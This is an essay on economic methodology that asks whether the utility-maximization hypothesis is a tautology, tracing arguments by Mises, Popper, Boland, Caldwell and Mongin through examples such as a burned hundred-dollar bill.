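# Is utility maximization a tautology? The dispute in economic methodology and its bearing on AI systems

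## What the charge says

Utility maximization is the standard assumption in economics that a person facing several options takes the one they rank highest. Suppose three people each find a hundred-dollar bill. Anna gives hers to a stranger, Ben puts his in his wallet, and Carla burns hers. An economist can say that all three maximized utility because Anna cares about the stranger, Ben about what the money will buy, and Carla about making a gesture or perhaps watching the money burn. If Anna had burned her bill and Carla had given hers away, the economist could give the same explanations with the names swapped.

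Critics have objected since at least the 1930s that an assumption that fits all three people does not explain the behavior of any of them. In its strict form, the charge is that the maximization hypothesis, the claim that every decision-maker maximizes something, rules nothing out, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Three replies are well known. The philosopher Karl Popper kept a principle of this sort while calling it false. The economist Lawrence Boland held that nobody could ever show the hypothesis to be false, and that this was not a flaw. George Stigler and Gary Becker, of the University of Chicago, asked economists to stop explaining behavior by differences or changes in taste.

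Angry Bear's *Zombie Rationality*, a blog post on rational choice models, proves the mathematical half of the charge by contradiction. Suppose that some series of actions fits no utility function. An agent who wants only to make life hard for economic modelers could get one unit of utility from carrying out such a series and zero from anything else. The series is then the agent's best choice, so it does fit a utility function, which contradicts the supposition. The same method works for any record of behavior, by assigning 1 to what the person did and 0 to everything else. A function that gives every option the same number also works, because any choice is optimal for a person who is indifferent among all options.

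The proof is sound, but the utility functions it supplies are of little use because they are constructed after the choice has been made. A function that assigns 1 to Carla burning one bill can't be used to predict what she will do with a second. In practice, economists usually assume more than the bare hypothesis, such as a fixed list of options and a stable ranking, and with those additions some sets of choices do conflict with the theory.

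People often confuse the charge with an older complaint, described by Nurmi, that the model of economic man must fail because many people aim at the best outcome for their families, children or pets rather than at their own utility. This complaint assumes that utility means self-interest, but the theory doesn't require that. Anna's ranking can put the stranger's good at the top. The older complaint also conflicts with the charge that the hypothesis fits everybody, because it implies that the hypothesis is false of generous people.

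### Rankings and numbers

A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of options. Completeness means that for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if she ranks giving at least as high as keeping, and keeping at least as high as burning, she also ranks giving at least as high as burning. A utility function assigns higher numbers to more preferred options and equal numbers to ties. Rationalizing a set of choices means finding an ordering or a utility function under which every one of them was a best choice.

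Here is an ordering that rationalizes Anna's gift, with two utility functions that represent it.

| Option | Place in Anna's ranking | Utility function A | Utility function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the bill away | 1 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Keep it | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Burn it | 3 | 1 | −40 |

The two columns of utilities carry the same information because only the order of the numbers counts. The gap of 993 between giving and keeping in function B does not make Anna more generous than the gap of 1 in function A, and any other numbers in the same order would serve as well. But numbers can represent her preferences only if those preferences form a ranking. If Anna preferred giving to keeping, keeping to burning and burning to giving, the number for giving would have to be larger than itself. Maximizing utility therefore means choosing an option that no other available option outranks. People can do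 this without having any numbers in mind, which is why Nurmi writes that people who act on complete and transitive preferences act "as if" they were maximizing the value of a function.

Three options can be ranked in thirteen different orders if ties are allowed. Giving is at the top, alone or tied, in six of them, so Anna's gift eliminates the other seven. Burning or keeping the bill would also have left six. An observer can therefore learn something from each choice about which ranking Anna has, assuming she has one, but no single choice is evidence against that assumption.

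### Four things critics may mean

Much of the dispute depends on words that economists have used loosely. A tautology is a statement that is true by its logical form or by definition, such as "either Carla burned the bill or she did not." A statement is falsifiable if some possible finite set of observations would contradict it, and verifiable if some such set would establish it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, because one black swan would refute it, but no number of white swans would verify it. A metaphysical statement, in Popper and Boland's sense, is about the world but is neither verifiable nor falsifiable, such as "every event has a cause."

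No observation can refute a tautology or a metaphysical statement, so it is easy to slide from "nobody could refute it" to "it is true by definition." In *The Methodology of Economic Model Building*, Boland (1989) distinguishes the two by whether they can be false. A statement that can be false is not a tautology, even if nobody could ever find out that it is false.

Suppose Carla tells her friends afterwards that she burned the money even though she would rather have kept it. How an economist interprets her behavior depends on which of four positions the economist holds, and the charge of tautology means something different for each position.

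The maximization hypothesis may be true by definition. If preferring an option just means choosing it, then Carla preferred burning, even if she tells her friends otherwise. If an economist finds it self-contradictory to suppose that someone could choose and fail to maximize, that economist's hypothesis is a tautology. Much textbook reasoning is also true by definition, and harmlessly so. Boland's example is a consumer with free tomatoes who picks ten pounds of them. If ten pounds maximizes the consumer's utility, then one more tomato would lower it, and marginal utility (the utility that a little more would add) is zero at ten pounds. These conclusions follow from the geometry of a curve with a peak and would hold whatever the axes represented. Boland notes that whether the consumer does maximize utility is a separate question.

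Another economist may grant that Carla could be a real exception who acted on no ranking, but deny that anyone could detect this. If people can fail to maximize but no finite record of their conduct would show it, the hypothesis is about the world but unfalsifiable. Geoffrey Hodgson takes this view in an essay for the website Evonomics and considers this a flaw in the theory. He argues that utility maximization is not a tautology, because it could be false, but that it is consistent with any behavior anyone could observe, so it identifies no specific cause and explains no particular act. Economists have published papers that present rats and fish as maximizers, and Hodgson adds that a car's behavior would also fit some utility function.

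Some function always fits, as the proof above showed, so if "maximizes utility" means only "behaves in a way that some function fits," the hypothesis cannot be false and is a tautology. Hodgson can be right that it could be false only if the phrase means something stronger, that the agent's own ranking causes the choice. A motor car has no such ranking, so only the weaker claim is true of cars. Carla may or may not have such a ranking. Much of the disagreement over the word "tautology" arises because some writers mean the weaker claim and others the stronger.

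Other critics think the hypothesis is plainly false and accuse economists of shielding it. They see Carla as a counterexample, to which an economist responds that she may have thought the bill was counterfeit, or that her tastes may have changed as she struck the match. Saving a hypothesis from a contrary observation by changing some other assumption is called immunization. Critics can detect it by checking what economists revise when people's behavior contradicts their predictions. Observations count against an immunized hypothesis, unlike a metaphysical one, but only in combination with other assumptions, so economists have to decide which to reject. They may be right to reject one of the other assumptions, since people do mistake real bills for counterfeits.

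Finally, the economist may be asserting nothing about Carla, but following a rule for building theories: "Look for a ranking under which burning the bill was her best choice." A rule is neither true nor false, though following one can be a waste of time. An economist who treats this as a rule would give it up because it had stopped leading to good theories, not because it had been wrong about people. Carla's confession could not refute it, but a long run of explanations no better than "she must have liked the flame" would be a reason to drop it.

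### From Mises to Samuelson

The economists who first argued about this did not separate the four positions, and some held two at once. Ludwig von Mises, of the Austrian school, thought that the basic principle of economics is that human action is purposeful, and that people know this a priori, by reflection and without evidence, as they know logic. Mises (1949), in *The Epistemological Problems of the Sciences of Human Action*, describes the propositions of his science as "not subject to verification or falsification on the ground of experience and facts." His concept of action requires only that a person believe the means will work, so a peasant who wants a rich crop is acting whether he performs magical rites, goes on a pilgrimage, offers a candle to a saint or uses better fertilizer.

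Mises accepted that this kind of reasoning yields only tautologies, but he denied that this made it worthless. He pointed out that the concept of a right-angled triangle already contains Pythagoras's theorem, yet nobody denies that geometry adds to knowledge. The comparison is fair to long deductions, which can surprise the person who makes them. It is weaker as a defence of the starting point, the principle that action is purposeful. A surveyor who has measured two sides of a right-angled triangle can work out the third from Pythagoras's theorem, but nobody can work out the peasant's purpose from the principle that action is purposeful.

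Scheall (2016), in *What is Extreme about Mises' Extreme Apriorism?*, distinguishes between how much an economist exempts from testing and why. By Scheall's account, Mises exempted only one axiom, about purposeful action. His justification was the extreme part, because he held that pure reason makes the axiom certain and that no experience could undermine it. An economist who exempts the same axiom as a convention, a plain fact of everyday life or a mere assumption makes a much smaller claim. Popper disagreed with Mises even more, since he thought the corresponding principle was false.

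Meanwhile, Lionel Robbins had broadened the scope of economics. In 1932 he defined it as the science that studies human behavior as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses" (quoted in Hausman's *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics*). A century earlier, John Stuart Mill had tied the subject to the production of wealth. Carla's fire falls outside Mill's definition but within Robbins's, because a hundred dollars has other uses and she chose this one. Hausman doubts that economists have ever kept to the boundary Robbins drew, but they like to think of their subject in his terms. A theory meant to cover an aspect of all human action is more open to the question of what it excludes than a theory of trade is.

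In 1934, Alan Sweezy criticized a sentence by the American economist Irving Fisher, "each individual acts as he desires." He objected that we can discover people's desires only by looking at their acts, so the sentence reduces to "each individual acts as he acts." Rothbard (1956) answered on behalf of Mises in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*. He traced the objection to the belief that an unfalsifiable statement must be an empty definition, and he was right that this does not follow. He then argued that desires are part of the concept of action, which distinguishes people from stones and planets. A year later, in a passage that Mises Daily quotes, he called the axiom a law of reality that is "empirically meaningful and true" even though no conceivable observation would refute it. Mises himself regarded it as a law of thought.

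The answer does not resolve Sweezy's point about circularity, which concerns explanation more than truth. If the burned bill is the only evidence that Carla wanted to burn it, the want may be real and still explain nothing. Boland similarly argues that a circular model of market prices is at best a description. The problem is worse for Rothbard because he refused to assume that a person's ranking lasts from one moment to the next, so what Carla did today gives him no reason to expect anything of her tomorrow.

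Terence Hutchison generalized the complaint in *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory* (1938), where he demanded that economists put forward propositions that evidence could in principle contradict. He attacked Mises by name in the book and continued to do so for decades. Boland reports that most historians credit the book with bringing falsifiability into economics. Hutchison took the idea from Popper, mainly to keep tautologies out of economics. His colleagues paid little attention at first.

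Economists gave more attention to Paul Samuelson, whose *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) became a standard graduate text. Samuelson sought "meaningful theorems," meaning hypotheses about empirical data that "could conceivably be refuted, if only under ideal conditions." Backhouse (2015), in *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis*, shows that he had adopted this aim by the end of 1937 and built his 1940 doctoral thesis around it. The thesis treats maximization as a hypothesis and does not claim that it is true a priori. The hypothesis is that the equilibrium of a consumer or a firm is equivalent to the maximization or minimization of "some magnitude." Samuelson hoped to derive from it results that data could contradict, such as how purchases respond to prices. But unless the magnitude is specified, the hypothesis is no more specific than Carla's fondness for the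 flame. In consumer theory, the refutable content came from a few added axioms requiring a buyer's choices to be consistent with one another. Samuelson recalled in 1950 that he had suddenly realized these axioms let him dispense with almost every notion of utility.

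## Popper's rationality principle: false, nearly empty and kept

Hutchison had taken the idea of falsifiability from Popper, but Popper himself advised social scientists to build their explanations on a principle he considered false, and to keep that principle when the explanations failed. He gave this advice in a 1963 lecture to Harvard's economics department. An extract appeared in French in 1967 and in English, as "The Rationality Principle," in 1985. The full text, "Models, Instruments, and Truth," came out only in 1994.

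Popper's rationality principle is that people always act "in a manner appropriate to the situation in which they find themselves." In *Popper and the Rationality Principle* (1993), Lagueux finds Popper's short essay on the principle deeply disconcerting because Popper is so closely identified with falsificationism. The principle is part of what Popper called situational analysis, a method he took from economics. He wrote in his autobiography that he was trying to generalize marginal utility theory so that the other social sciences could use it, as Palacio-Vera and Ayala note in *Popper's 'Rationality Principle' reconsidered* (2016).

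### From a situation to an act

Popper's example is Richard, a man in a hurry to cross a road. Suppose a researcher wants to explain his erratic path. As Miller sets out in *The Rationality Principle Idealized* (2012), she starts with the physical obstacles, such as moving cars, and adds the institutions that affect him, such as traffic signals and the rules of the road. She then gives Richard an aim, to reach the other side quickly and safely, and the knowledge he needs to pursue it. Together these form her model of the situation, but the model alone doesn't imply where Richard will walk. To derive his path, she adds the rationality principle, the assumption that he does what suits his aim and knowledge in these surroundings.

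Popper compared the rationality principle with Newton's laws. A model of the solar system lists the planets' masses and positions, but an astronomer also needs the laws of motion to work out where the planets will go. Popper said that such laws "animate" the model, and he thought that the rationality principle does the same for every model in the social sciences.

Popper leaves out that Richard may be humming Verdi or thinking about Sanskrit texts as he walks, because anybody with Richard's aim and knowledge would take much the same path. Gorton (2006), in *Popperian Situational Analysis*, explains that the models describe typical people in typical situations, so an individual's quirks don't belong in them even if they have some effect. Similarly, Popper thought that when businesspeople report motives other than profit on a questionnaire, their answers do not necessarily count against the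 theory that firms set prices to maximize profit.

Notturno stresses in *Truth, Rationality, and the Situation* (2013) that aims belong to the model, not to the principle. When an economist assumes that shoppers maximize utility within a budget, that assumption is about the shoppers' situation, and the principle adds only that they act in a way that suits the situation. Popper's principle therefore assumes less about people than the theory of preference orderings does. Richard needs an aim and some information, but he doesn't need a complete and transitive ranking of all the ways to cross a road.

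To explain by this method why Carla burned the bill, an economist has to specify what she wanted. Perhaps she wanted to show her friends that money means nothing to her, and she knew they were watching. Together with the principle, this model implies that she would not put the bill in her wallet. It also implies that she would not have had this reason to get rid of the bill if she had been alone, and an economist can look for evidence about that. But giving the bill to a stranger would have served her aim just as well, so the model does not explain why she burned it.

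Latsis raised the general objection that the method explains a particular act only in "single exit" situations, where just one option suits the person's aims. Frederick (2013), in *Popper, Rationality and The Possibility of Social Science*, gives the example of a customer choosing between two equally competent plumbers who quote the same price. He replies that showing the customer's choice was one of a few suitable options still partly explains it. This explanation is weaker, though, and supports only the prediction that the customer will hire one plumber or the other.

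### The pedestrian and the driver

Popper took his two best-known test cases from traffic. A pedestrian jumps out of the way of a car and into the path of a cyclist he hasn't seen. With a better view he could have avoided both, but his jump was appropriate to what he saw. In the other case, a flustered driver can see that a space is too small for his car but is so exasperated that he tries to force it in anyway. Popper holds that the driver's behavior is inappropriate even to the situation as the driver sees it. The principle is that people always act appropriately to their situation, so one such driver is enough to make it false.

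Popper thought that some strange acts still fit the rationality principle. He argued that a general who loses a battle through limited experience or an overexcited imagination may still act appropriately to the battle as he sees it. He also cited Freud, who explained a neurosis as a reasonable way for a small child to cope with a situation he could not handle better. Miller objects that this explains how the neurosis began but not why the grown man keeps it after his situation has changed.

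The driver is a counterexample only if Popper can limit the aims that a researcher may attribute to the driver. Lagueux points out that the driver may need to vent his frustration, or may want to show how absurd it is to try to park in a badly run city. Trying to force the car into the space would serve either aim. Popper excludes such aims because he takes "see" literally, so the situation includes the car and the space as the driver perceives them, but not the satisfaction he might get from a hopeless attempt. Lagueux thinks this boundary is much harder to draw than Popper supposed.

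The philosopher Peter Winch had a related worry, which Miller illustrates with chess. A player in a tournament tries to win, but a player who wants to flatter his boss may lose on purpose. Both follow the same rules, and an observer who can attribute any aim to them can call any move appropriate. Miller concludes that researchers need evidence about people's aims, for instance from asking them. Popper wanted to do without this kind of psychological evidence. In the driver's case, Frederick expects that flustered drivers who reflected on their aims and circumstances would admit that they had not acted suitably. If a driver does admit this, a researcher who still insists that he was protesting about parking needs a reason other than the attempt itself.

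### Keeping the principle after a failed test

Suppose a researcher predicts that Richard will wait at the curb, but Richard walks. The model, the principle or both must be wrong. Popper's policy was to keep the principle and revise the model, which immunizes the principle against refutation. He openly recommended this and defended it with four undeveloped arguments in a paragraph of about fifteen lines.

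Popper's main argument for keeping the principle is that "we learn more if we blame our situational model." We already know that people sometimes act inappropriately, so another exception adds little to our understanding of society, while a better model may add a lot. If Richard walks out against the lights, a researcher who doesn't dismiss him as irrational may discover that a parked van hid the signal. Gorton compares this use of the principle to a searchlight, because it leads researchers to look for facts about the situation that they had missed.

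This is good advice for the start of an investigation, but it is less convincing when the exceptions form a pattern. We can know that people sometimes act inappropriately without knowing when or how. Miller gives an example based on experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A person receives $200 and chooses between another $100 for certain and an even chance of another $200 or nothing. In a second problem, the person receives $400 and chooses between giving back $100 for certain and an even chance of giving back $200 or nothing. The sure option leaves $300 in both problems, and the gamble leaves $200 or $400. Yet people who take the sure $100 in the first problem tend to gamble in the second. A follower of Popper could revise the model so that people see a gain in the first problem and a loss in the second. But the revised model would still not explain why seeing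 a loss makes them gamble, and the explanation has more to do with people than with their situation.

Popper also argued that the principle is "sufficiently near to the truth," so when an explanation fails drastically, the principle alone is unlikely to be the cause. Lagueux replies that this argument is valid only statistically. If a researcher has correctly described the car, the space, the driver's aim and his perception, only the principle can be at fault. That the principle holds in most other cases is no reason to blame the true parts of the explanation.

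Even as a statistical argument, Popper's case for blaming the model depends on how good the models are. Suppose that people act appropriately in 95 percent of cases, that half of researchers' models are correct, and that a wrong model always leads to a wrong prediction. The model will then be wrong in about 95 percent of failed predictions, so blaming it will nearly always be right. But if 99 percent of the models are correct, the model will be wrong in only about 17 percent of failures, and blaming it will usually be a mistake. The rationality principle is equally near the truth in both cases. Popper therefore also needs the premise that social scientists' models are often wrong, which is plausible but becomes less so as the models improve.

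Popper also argues that any attempt to replace the principle leads to "complete arbitrariness in our model-building." A researcher who can say that people act on whims can invent a new whim for each event. Frederick develops this point into what seems to me the most persuasive defense of Popper's policy. If researchers drop the principle only when their favorite model fails, they count every success in the model's favor and dismiss every failure as irrational behavior, so nothing can refute the model.

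The argument works against dropping the principle selectively, but not against replacing it with something that has definite content, such as a psychological law that researchers apply to everyone and test independently. Keeping the principle does not prevent arbitrary explanations either, because a researcher can invent aims as easily as whims. The explanation "she must have liked the flame" fits the principle but is as arbitrary as "she acted on a whim."

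Finally, Popper observed that nearly all rival models use the principle, so a test between them does not test the principle itself. If one researcher says that Richard stopped for a policeman and another says that he stopped for a siren, both assume that he acted appropriately, and the success of either model gives no reason to doubt that assumption. Popper is right about such tests, but his argument depends on which models social scientists currently use. It will no longer apply once someone offers a serious rival that does without the principle. And if all the models that share an assumption keep failing, that is a reason to suspect the assumption.

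Miller concludes that none of the four arguments establishes that the principle belongs in every theory. Lagueux thinks this standard is too strict, because the arguments support a decision about method, not a claim about people. Popper's preference for the more falsifiable of two equally successful hypotheses is also a decision that he could not prove from evidence. Lagueux is right that a decision about method doesn't need a proof. But social scientists can still judge it by its results, and Popper's arguments give them little guidance on when the results would be bad enough to reverse it.

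### Whether Popper contradicted himself

In 1983 Latsis called Popper's account obscure and collected the labels Popper had given the principle in different places, a list that Palacio-Vera and Ayala repeat. In some places Popper called the principle "clearly false" and "not a priori valid," but still "a good approximation to the truth." In others he called it "almost empty," or "the consequence of a methodological postulate." The first three labels are compatible, because a false statement can be close to the truth and can't be valid a priori. The other two are hard to reconcile with "clearly false." A nearly empty statement excludes hardly anything, so it is odd for one to be clearly false, and a postulate of method is a rule, which is neither true nor false.

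Even the 1994 text contains this conflict. In one passage Popper denies that the principle serves as a testable hypothesis, but he later calls it an empirical conjecture rather than a methodological principle. Ayala and Palacio-Vera's *Some Reflections on Popper's Approach to Rationality* (2015) reports Latsis's explanation that the principle is literally false, because situations do not strictly determine what people do, but close to the truth, because people tend to follow the logic of their situation.

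**Nadeau's two versions.** The philosopher Robert Nadeau argued in 1993 that Popper started the essay with one principle and ended it with another. In the objective version, people act appropriately to the situation as it is. The pedestrian who jumps in front of the cyclist falsifies this version. In the subjective version, people act appropriately to the situation as they see it. Nadeau thought that this version is an irrefutable metaphysical statement and that Popper finally adopted it. If he is right, "nearly empty" describes neither version well. The objective version has plenty of content, since every accident and misjudgment counts against it, and the subjective version has no testable content.

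Popper conceded part of this. In a note to the 1994 text, he distinguished the situation as it was, as the agent saw it, and as the agent could or ought to have seen it. As Miller explains, Popper accounted for a general's failure by comparing the battle as it was with the battle as the general saw it. He called people irrational when they did not see what they could have seen. But he did not tell social scientists which version of the principle to use.

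The flustered driver is a problem for Nadeau because Popper thinks the driver acts inappropriately even given how he sees the situation. If Popper is right, the subjective version is false too, so it can't be irrefutable. Nadeau's conclusion holds only if researchers may give the driver whatever aims and perceptions would make his actions appropriate. Latsis worried that they could do this with any behavior, because nobody can prove how an agent really saw a situation. Palacio-Vera and Ayala add that a researcher whose prediction fails can blame an unexpected change in people's beliefs. They still think subjective models can yield clear predictions, though failed predictions will be easier to excuse.

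Noretta Koertge, another philosopher of science, thought Popper underestimated both how much the principle asserts and how open it is to criticism. She noticed that his claims shifted over the years. He first applied the principle to sane people, and when he later extended it to madmen, he replaced "rational" with weaker words such as "adequate." In her own account of such explanations, the agent can have unreasonable beliefs and a poor way of deciding, but she must appraise her situation systematically, which someone acting in a blind panic does not do. So even a very tolerant version of the principle excludes something people do, and "nearly empty" understates its content.

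Lagueux believes that Popper was consistent. In his reading, Popper first classified the rationality principle as an empirical statement that is true in most cases but false as a universal claim. Popper then adopted a policy of revising the model, not the principle, when a test fails. The two positions are compatible because a researcher can believe that a principle has exceptions and still decide not to blame it for a failed test.

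On this reading, Popper meant by "nearly empty" that the principle requires very little of people. He contrasted it with rationality as a personal attitude, a readiness to correct one's beliefs in response to criticism, which he valued highly and many people lack. The driver can satisfy the principle without this attitude, just by driving past a space that he can see is too small.

Miller rejects this reading because Popper denied that the principle had much to do with the claim that people act rationally "in the main, or in most cases." Lagueux answers that Popper was denying only that most people have the critical attitude. The closing lines of the essay support Lagueux, since Popper defines that attitude and then makes a similar denial about rationality "in this sense." Miller's objection is stronger for the earlier passage, which has no such qualification.

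Frederick finds a different problem in Popper's two kinds of rationality. A person who knows she can be wrong may doubt that the option that looks best to her is best. She may try another to test her view, and this need not be irrational. A researcher who describes her aims and information correctly, and rightly thinks her rational, can therefore still fail to derive what she does.

Miller suggests that Popper meant the principle as something closer to an idealization, like a frictionless plane. Physicists treat planets as points and leave out meteorites and cosmic dust. Their model of the solar system is false because no planet is ever a point, regardless of how often the model fails. Popper's models likewise describe what people would do if nothing limited or distracted their thinking, though perhaps nobody is ever quite like this. On this reading, the principle is near the truth if it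 captures the part of human conduct that matters most for the explanation.

The idealization also explains why Popper could ignore motives. Physicists who treat gas molecules as perfectly elastic spheres don't have to describe what is inside them. Likewise, a researcher who assumes that Richard acts with perfect rationality doesn't have to describe his worries, though they may well affect how he walks. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, which first appeared as articles in 1944 and 1945, Popper had proposed that social scientists use completely rational behavior as a zero point and measure how far people depart from it.

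Miller applies this to Kahneman and Tversky's theory, which starts from people who want more money and then corrects for their weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. "Nearly empty" now describes the starting assumption, which contains very little information about people, although no prediction is possible without it. The idealization can't explain why people hate losing so much, because that is a departure from it. Miller concludes that the principle can't be the foundation of all social science that Popper had hoped for. His reading makes the best sense of the comparison with Newton but fits the driver less well, because Popper presented the driver as breaking the principle, not as falling slightly short of an ideal that nobody meets.

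Notturno, who edited the volume containing the 1994 text, treats the principle as a rule about what counts as a rational explanation of a social event, not as an empirical hypothesis. The explanation must show that people acted adequately to their situation, at least as they saw it. His example is NATO's failure to invite Slovenia to join in 1997. Many Slovenians said that madmen ran NATO, and perhaps they were right, but he regards this answer as an admission that one has no explanation. On this reading, the principle states no facts about NATO or anyone else, so it is completely empty rather than "nearly empty".

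The rule explains why Popper did not care that the principle was false. Notturno adds that Popper regarded every scientific model as false, because every model oversimplifies, and that whether to keep one depends on the problem. For example, a map that wrongly puts Vienna's cathedral on the edge of the city can still show that the cathedral is not in Graz. The main evidence against this reading is that Popper called the principle an empirical conjecture when he considered the choice himself. Miller also objects that a rule about what may count as an explanation is not part of any explanation, whereas Newton's laws are part of an astronomer's explanation.

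Notturno thinks economists neglected Popper's principle partly because they want to predict and influence events, while Popper wanted to explain past ones. At a conference in Budapest, Notturno heard several social scientists explain NATO's decision about Slovenia as a rational response to the situation. Many of them forecast that Slovenia would get in by 1999 (it joined in 2004). He wrote that if they were wrong, they would analyze the situation again and look for a rational explanation of that outcome too.

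## Boland's defense: unfalsifiable but not a tautology

Boland argued in 1981 that nobody could ever find out whether the maximization hypothesis is false, so its critics were wasting their time. He made the argument in *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, published in the *American Economic Review*, and restated it in *The Principles of Economics* (1992). "Neoclassical" refers to the mainstream school of economics, which explains prices and quantities as the result of people and firms maximizing something within their means.

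### Simon, Leibenstein and Shackle

Boland was answering three economists. Herbert Simon held that people do not maximize anything. He said they "satisfice," meaning they look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find one. A man selling a car, for example, might take the first offer above $5,000 without asking whether a better one would come along. Harvey Leibenstein studied slack in firms, the gap between what a firm produces and what it could produce with the same workers and machines. He argued that the people who run a firm do not necessarily aim at profit, that people often do not maximize at all, and that economists need a theory in which maximizing is a special case. George Shackle thought maximizing was impossible because a person would need to know what would come of each option to pick the best one, and nobody knows that much about the future.

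Boland gives Shackle two answers. First, although nobody can prove a general theory from a finite number of observations, a consumer's theory about what she will enjoy may still be true. Second, she doesn't need a true theory to choose, because she can take whatever she believes is best. Suppose Ben spends his hundred dollars on a concert ticket, expecting to enjoy the concert more than anything else he could buy, and hates it. By Boland's standard, he still maximized. Boland's answers show that people can maximize, but in a weaker sense than Shackle meant, much as Popper weakened his principle when he moved from the situation as it is to the situation as the agent sees it. Shackle was writing about conduct that is "demonstrably optimal," and Ben's was not, so both economists could be right.

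Simon and Leibenstein objected instead that people do not always maximize, and Simon thought that maximizing often demands more calculation than people can manage. Boland asks how they could know that people don't always maximize, since people's reports of how they decide are unreliable and nobody can watch the decision. A researcher can instead test what follows from the hypothesis. One consequence in consumer theory is the Slutsky equation, which divides the effect of a price change into two parts. When bread becomes more expensive, people switch to other foods, and they are also a little poorer. If a shopper buys more bread when she is richer, both effects should lead her to buy less of it at the higher price. If she bought more at the higher price, that would be evidence against utility maximization. Boland grants that such a test is logically possible, but he doubts that anyone could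 make the result convincing, because real shoppers face many more constraints than the standard theory includes.

Tests that rely on models have a further problem. In *Positive Economics as Optimistic Conventionalism*, Boland points out that economists have to add assumptions to a theory before they can get numbers out of it. A theory may imply only that people buy less of something as its price rises. To compare this with sales figures, an economist might assume a straight line with a slope of −4.2. If the figures don't fit, the economist can try any of infinitely many other slopes and curves. Boland concludes that nobody can refute a theory by refuting its models. He is right if critics have to refute the models one at a time. But if all the models share a prediction, such as that people buy less at higher prices, one clear failure of that prediction counts against them all.

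### "There is something they maximize"

These are reasons to think evidence against the hypothesis would be weak. Boland's main argument is that no one can refute the hypothesis, because of its logical form. His 1981 paper, as quoted in Mongin's *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986), gives the neoclassical premise as "For all decision makers there is something they maximize." Boland draws one conclusion from "all" and another from "something."

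Because the premise is about all decision-makers, nobody can verify it, just as nobody can verify that all swans are white. But one black swan would refute the statement about swans.

The word "something" is supposed to prevent a similar refutation here. Suppose a critic presents Carla as a person who maximizes nothing. Boland would ask how the critic knows that there isn't something she maximizes. The critic may be able to show that she doesn't maximize money, and perhaps that she doesn't maximize her friends' admiration, but the list of candidates has no end. To show that Carla is a counterexample, the critic would have to refute the statement "there is something that Carla maximizes," and Boland holds that no finite search can refute a statement that something exists.

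If the argument works, the hypothesis is neither verifiable nor falsifiable, and so it is metaphysical. Simon and Leibenstein may be right about people but can't prove it. Even a proof that some firm does not maximize profit would not refute the hypothesis, since the firm might be maximizing something else.

The logic comes from the philosopher John Watkins, who wrote about what he called all-and-some statements in 1957 and 1958. One example is "for every metal there is a melting point." Suppose a chemist heats a new metal to 3,000 degrees and it stays solid. This does not refute the statement, because the metal may melt at 4,000 degrees. If it does melt, the statement is still unverified, because other metals remain untested. Watkins applied this argument only to statements with an unlimited range. The chemist could refute the statement that every metal melts between 80 and 80.5 degrees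 by finding one that is still solid at 81.

Boland insists that the hypothesis is still not a tautology, because we can conceive of a person who maximizes nothing. He warns that economists sometimes create a tautology when they try to protect the hypothesis. To find the best of all possible bundles of goods, a consumer must have some view about an enormous number of them. Some theorists therefore claim only that she chose the best bundle in the neighborhood of the one she bought, but then they have to say how far the neighborhood extends. If they draw its boundary to suit the shape of her utility curve around that bundle, they have assumed what they set out to explain. Boland thinks they would do better to keep the metaphysical claim.

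Boland also argues that the claim is metaphysical because of how economists use it. Nobody can explain everything at once, so the members of any research program agree to leave some assumptions unquestioned. In neoclassical economics, maximization is the last assumption anyone would give up, and the program consists of finding a maximizing explanation for whatever happens. This argument is in tension with the one from logical form, because if the form of the hypothesis made it unfalsifiable, economists would not need to protect it by agreement.

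The philosopher Martin Hollis made an argument similar to Boland's in 1994 but called the hypothesis a tautology. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, reject that label. They define a maximizer as someone whose choices all fit a single ordering of the options, and point out that logic does not guarantee that anyone's choices will fit one. This supports Boland's view that the hypothesis could be false. It also casts doubt on his claim that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable, because an observer might come across choices that fit no ordering.

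### Glitch, cycles and baldness

Bruce Caldwell, a historian of economics, agreed with Boland in 1983 that the hypothesis is untestable, but for a different reason. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, he thought the problem was that it does not specify what people maximize. It is like saying that people maximize "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is.

Dasgupta and colleagues reply that the name doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is testable. If Carla maximizes glitch, her preferences must still be transitive. If she prefers giving the bill away to keeping it, and keeping it to burning it, she can't also prefer burning it to giving it away, whatever glitch is. Caldwell does have a point that the glitch hypothesis takes more evidence to refute. One burned bill refutes the claim that Carla maximizes money, but a critic needs several conflicting choices to refute the claim that she maximizes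 glitch.

Caldwell also argued that conflicting choices would prove little, because the person's tastes or information might have changed between them. Dasgupta and colleagues answer that, on their definition, a change of taste counts against the hypothesis because it departs from a single ordering. They still conclude that nobody can falsify the hypothesis, but only because an observer can't be sure what the person takes the options to be.

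Mongin had already attacked Boland's logic by stating Boland's premise precisely. Standard consumer theory assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that each bundle of goods is at least as good as itself. (Continuity means, roughly, that a tiny change in a bundle does not make its ranking jump.) Mongin shows that these four axioms together are equivalent to the statement that for every consumer there exists a continuous function V that represents his preferences. This is an all-and-some statement with an unlimited range, and V is Boland's "something."

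Now suppose that a consumer strictly prefers bundle α to bundle β, regards β as at least as good as γ, and regards γ as at least as good as α. Any function that represented these preferences would have to satisfy

V(α) > V(β) ≥ V(γ) ≥ V(α),

so V(α) would have to be greater than itself. No function can do that. Three preferences are enough to eliminate every candidate at once, including the ones nobody has thought of, so the critic does not have to search through an endless list. This is the kind of evidence that a critic would need for the claim with which Modarres-Mousavi (2002), in *Methodological Foundations for Bounded Rationality as a Primary Framework*, begins, that experiments have shown people departing from the maximization of any utility function.

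One of the three preferences has to be strict, though. A consumer who is indifferent among the bundles could take α over β, β over γ and γ over α without contradicting the theory. Besides the three choices, the critic therefore needs evidence that the consumer liked one bundle better than another.

Mongin also discusses an example of Simon's that helps locate the mistake in Boland's reasoning. Suppose the theory is that there is some constant k such that y = kx in every observation. If y is 2 when x is 1, and y is 5 when x is 2, there is no such constant, and we can know this without trying every number. Mongin then reverses the order to get the theory that for every observation there is some k such that y = kx. Now k can be 2 in the first observation and 2.5 in the second, and the theory excludes almost nothing.

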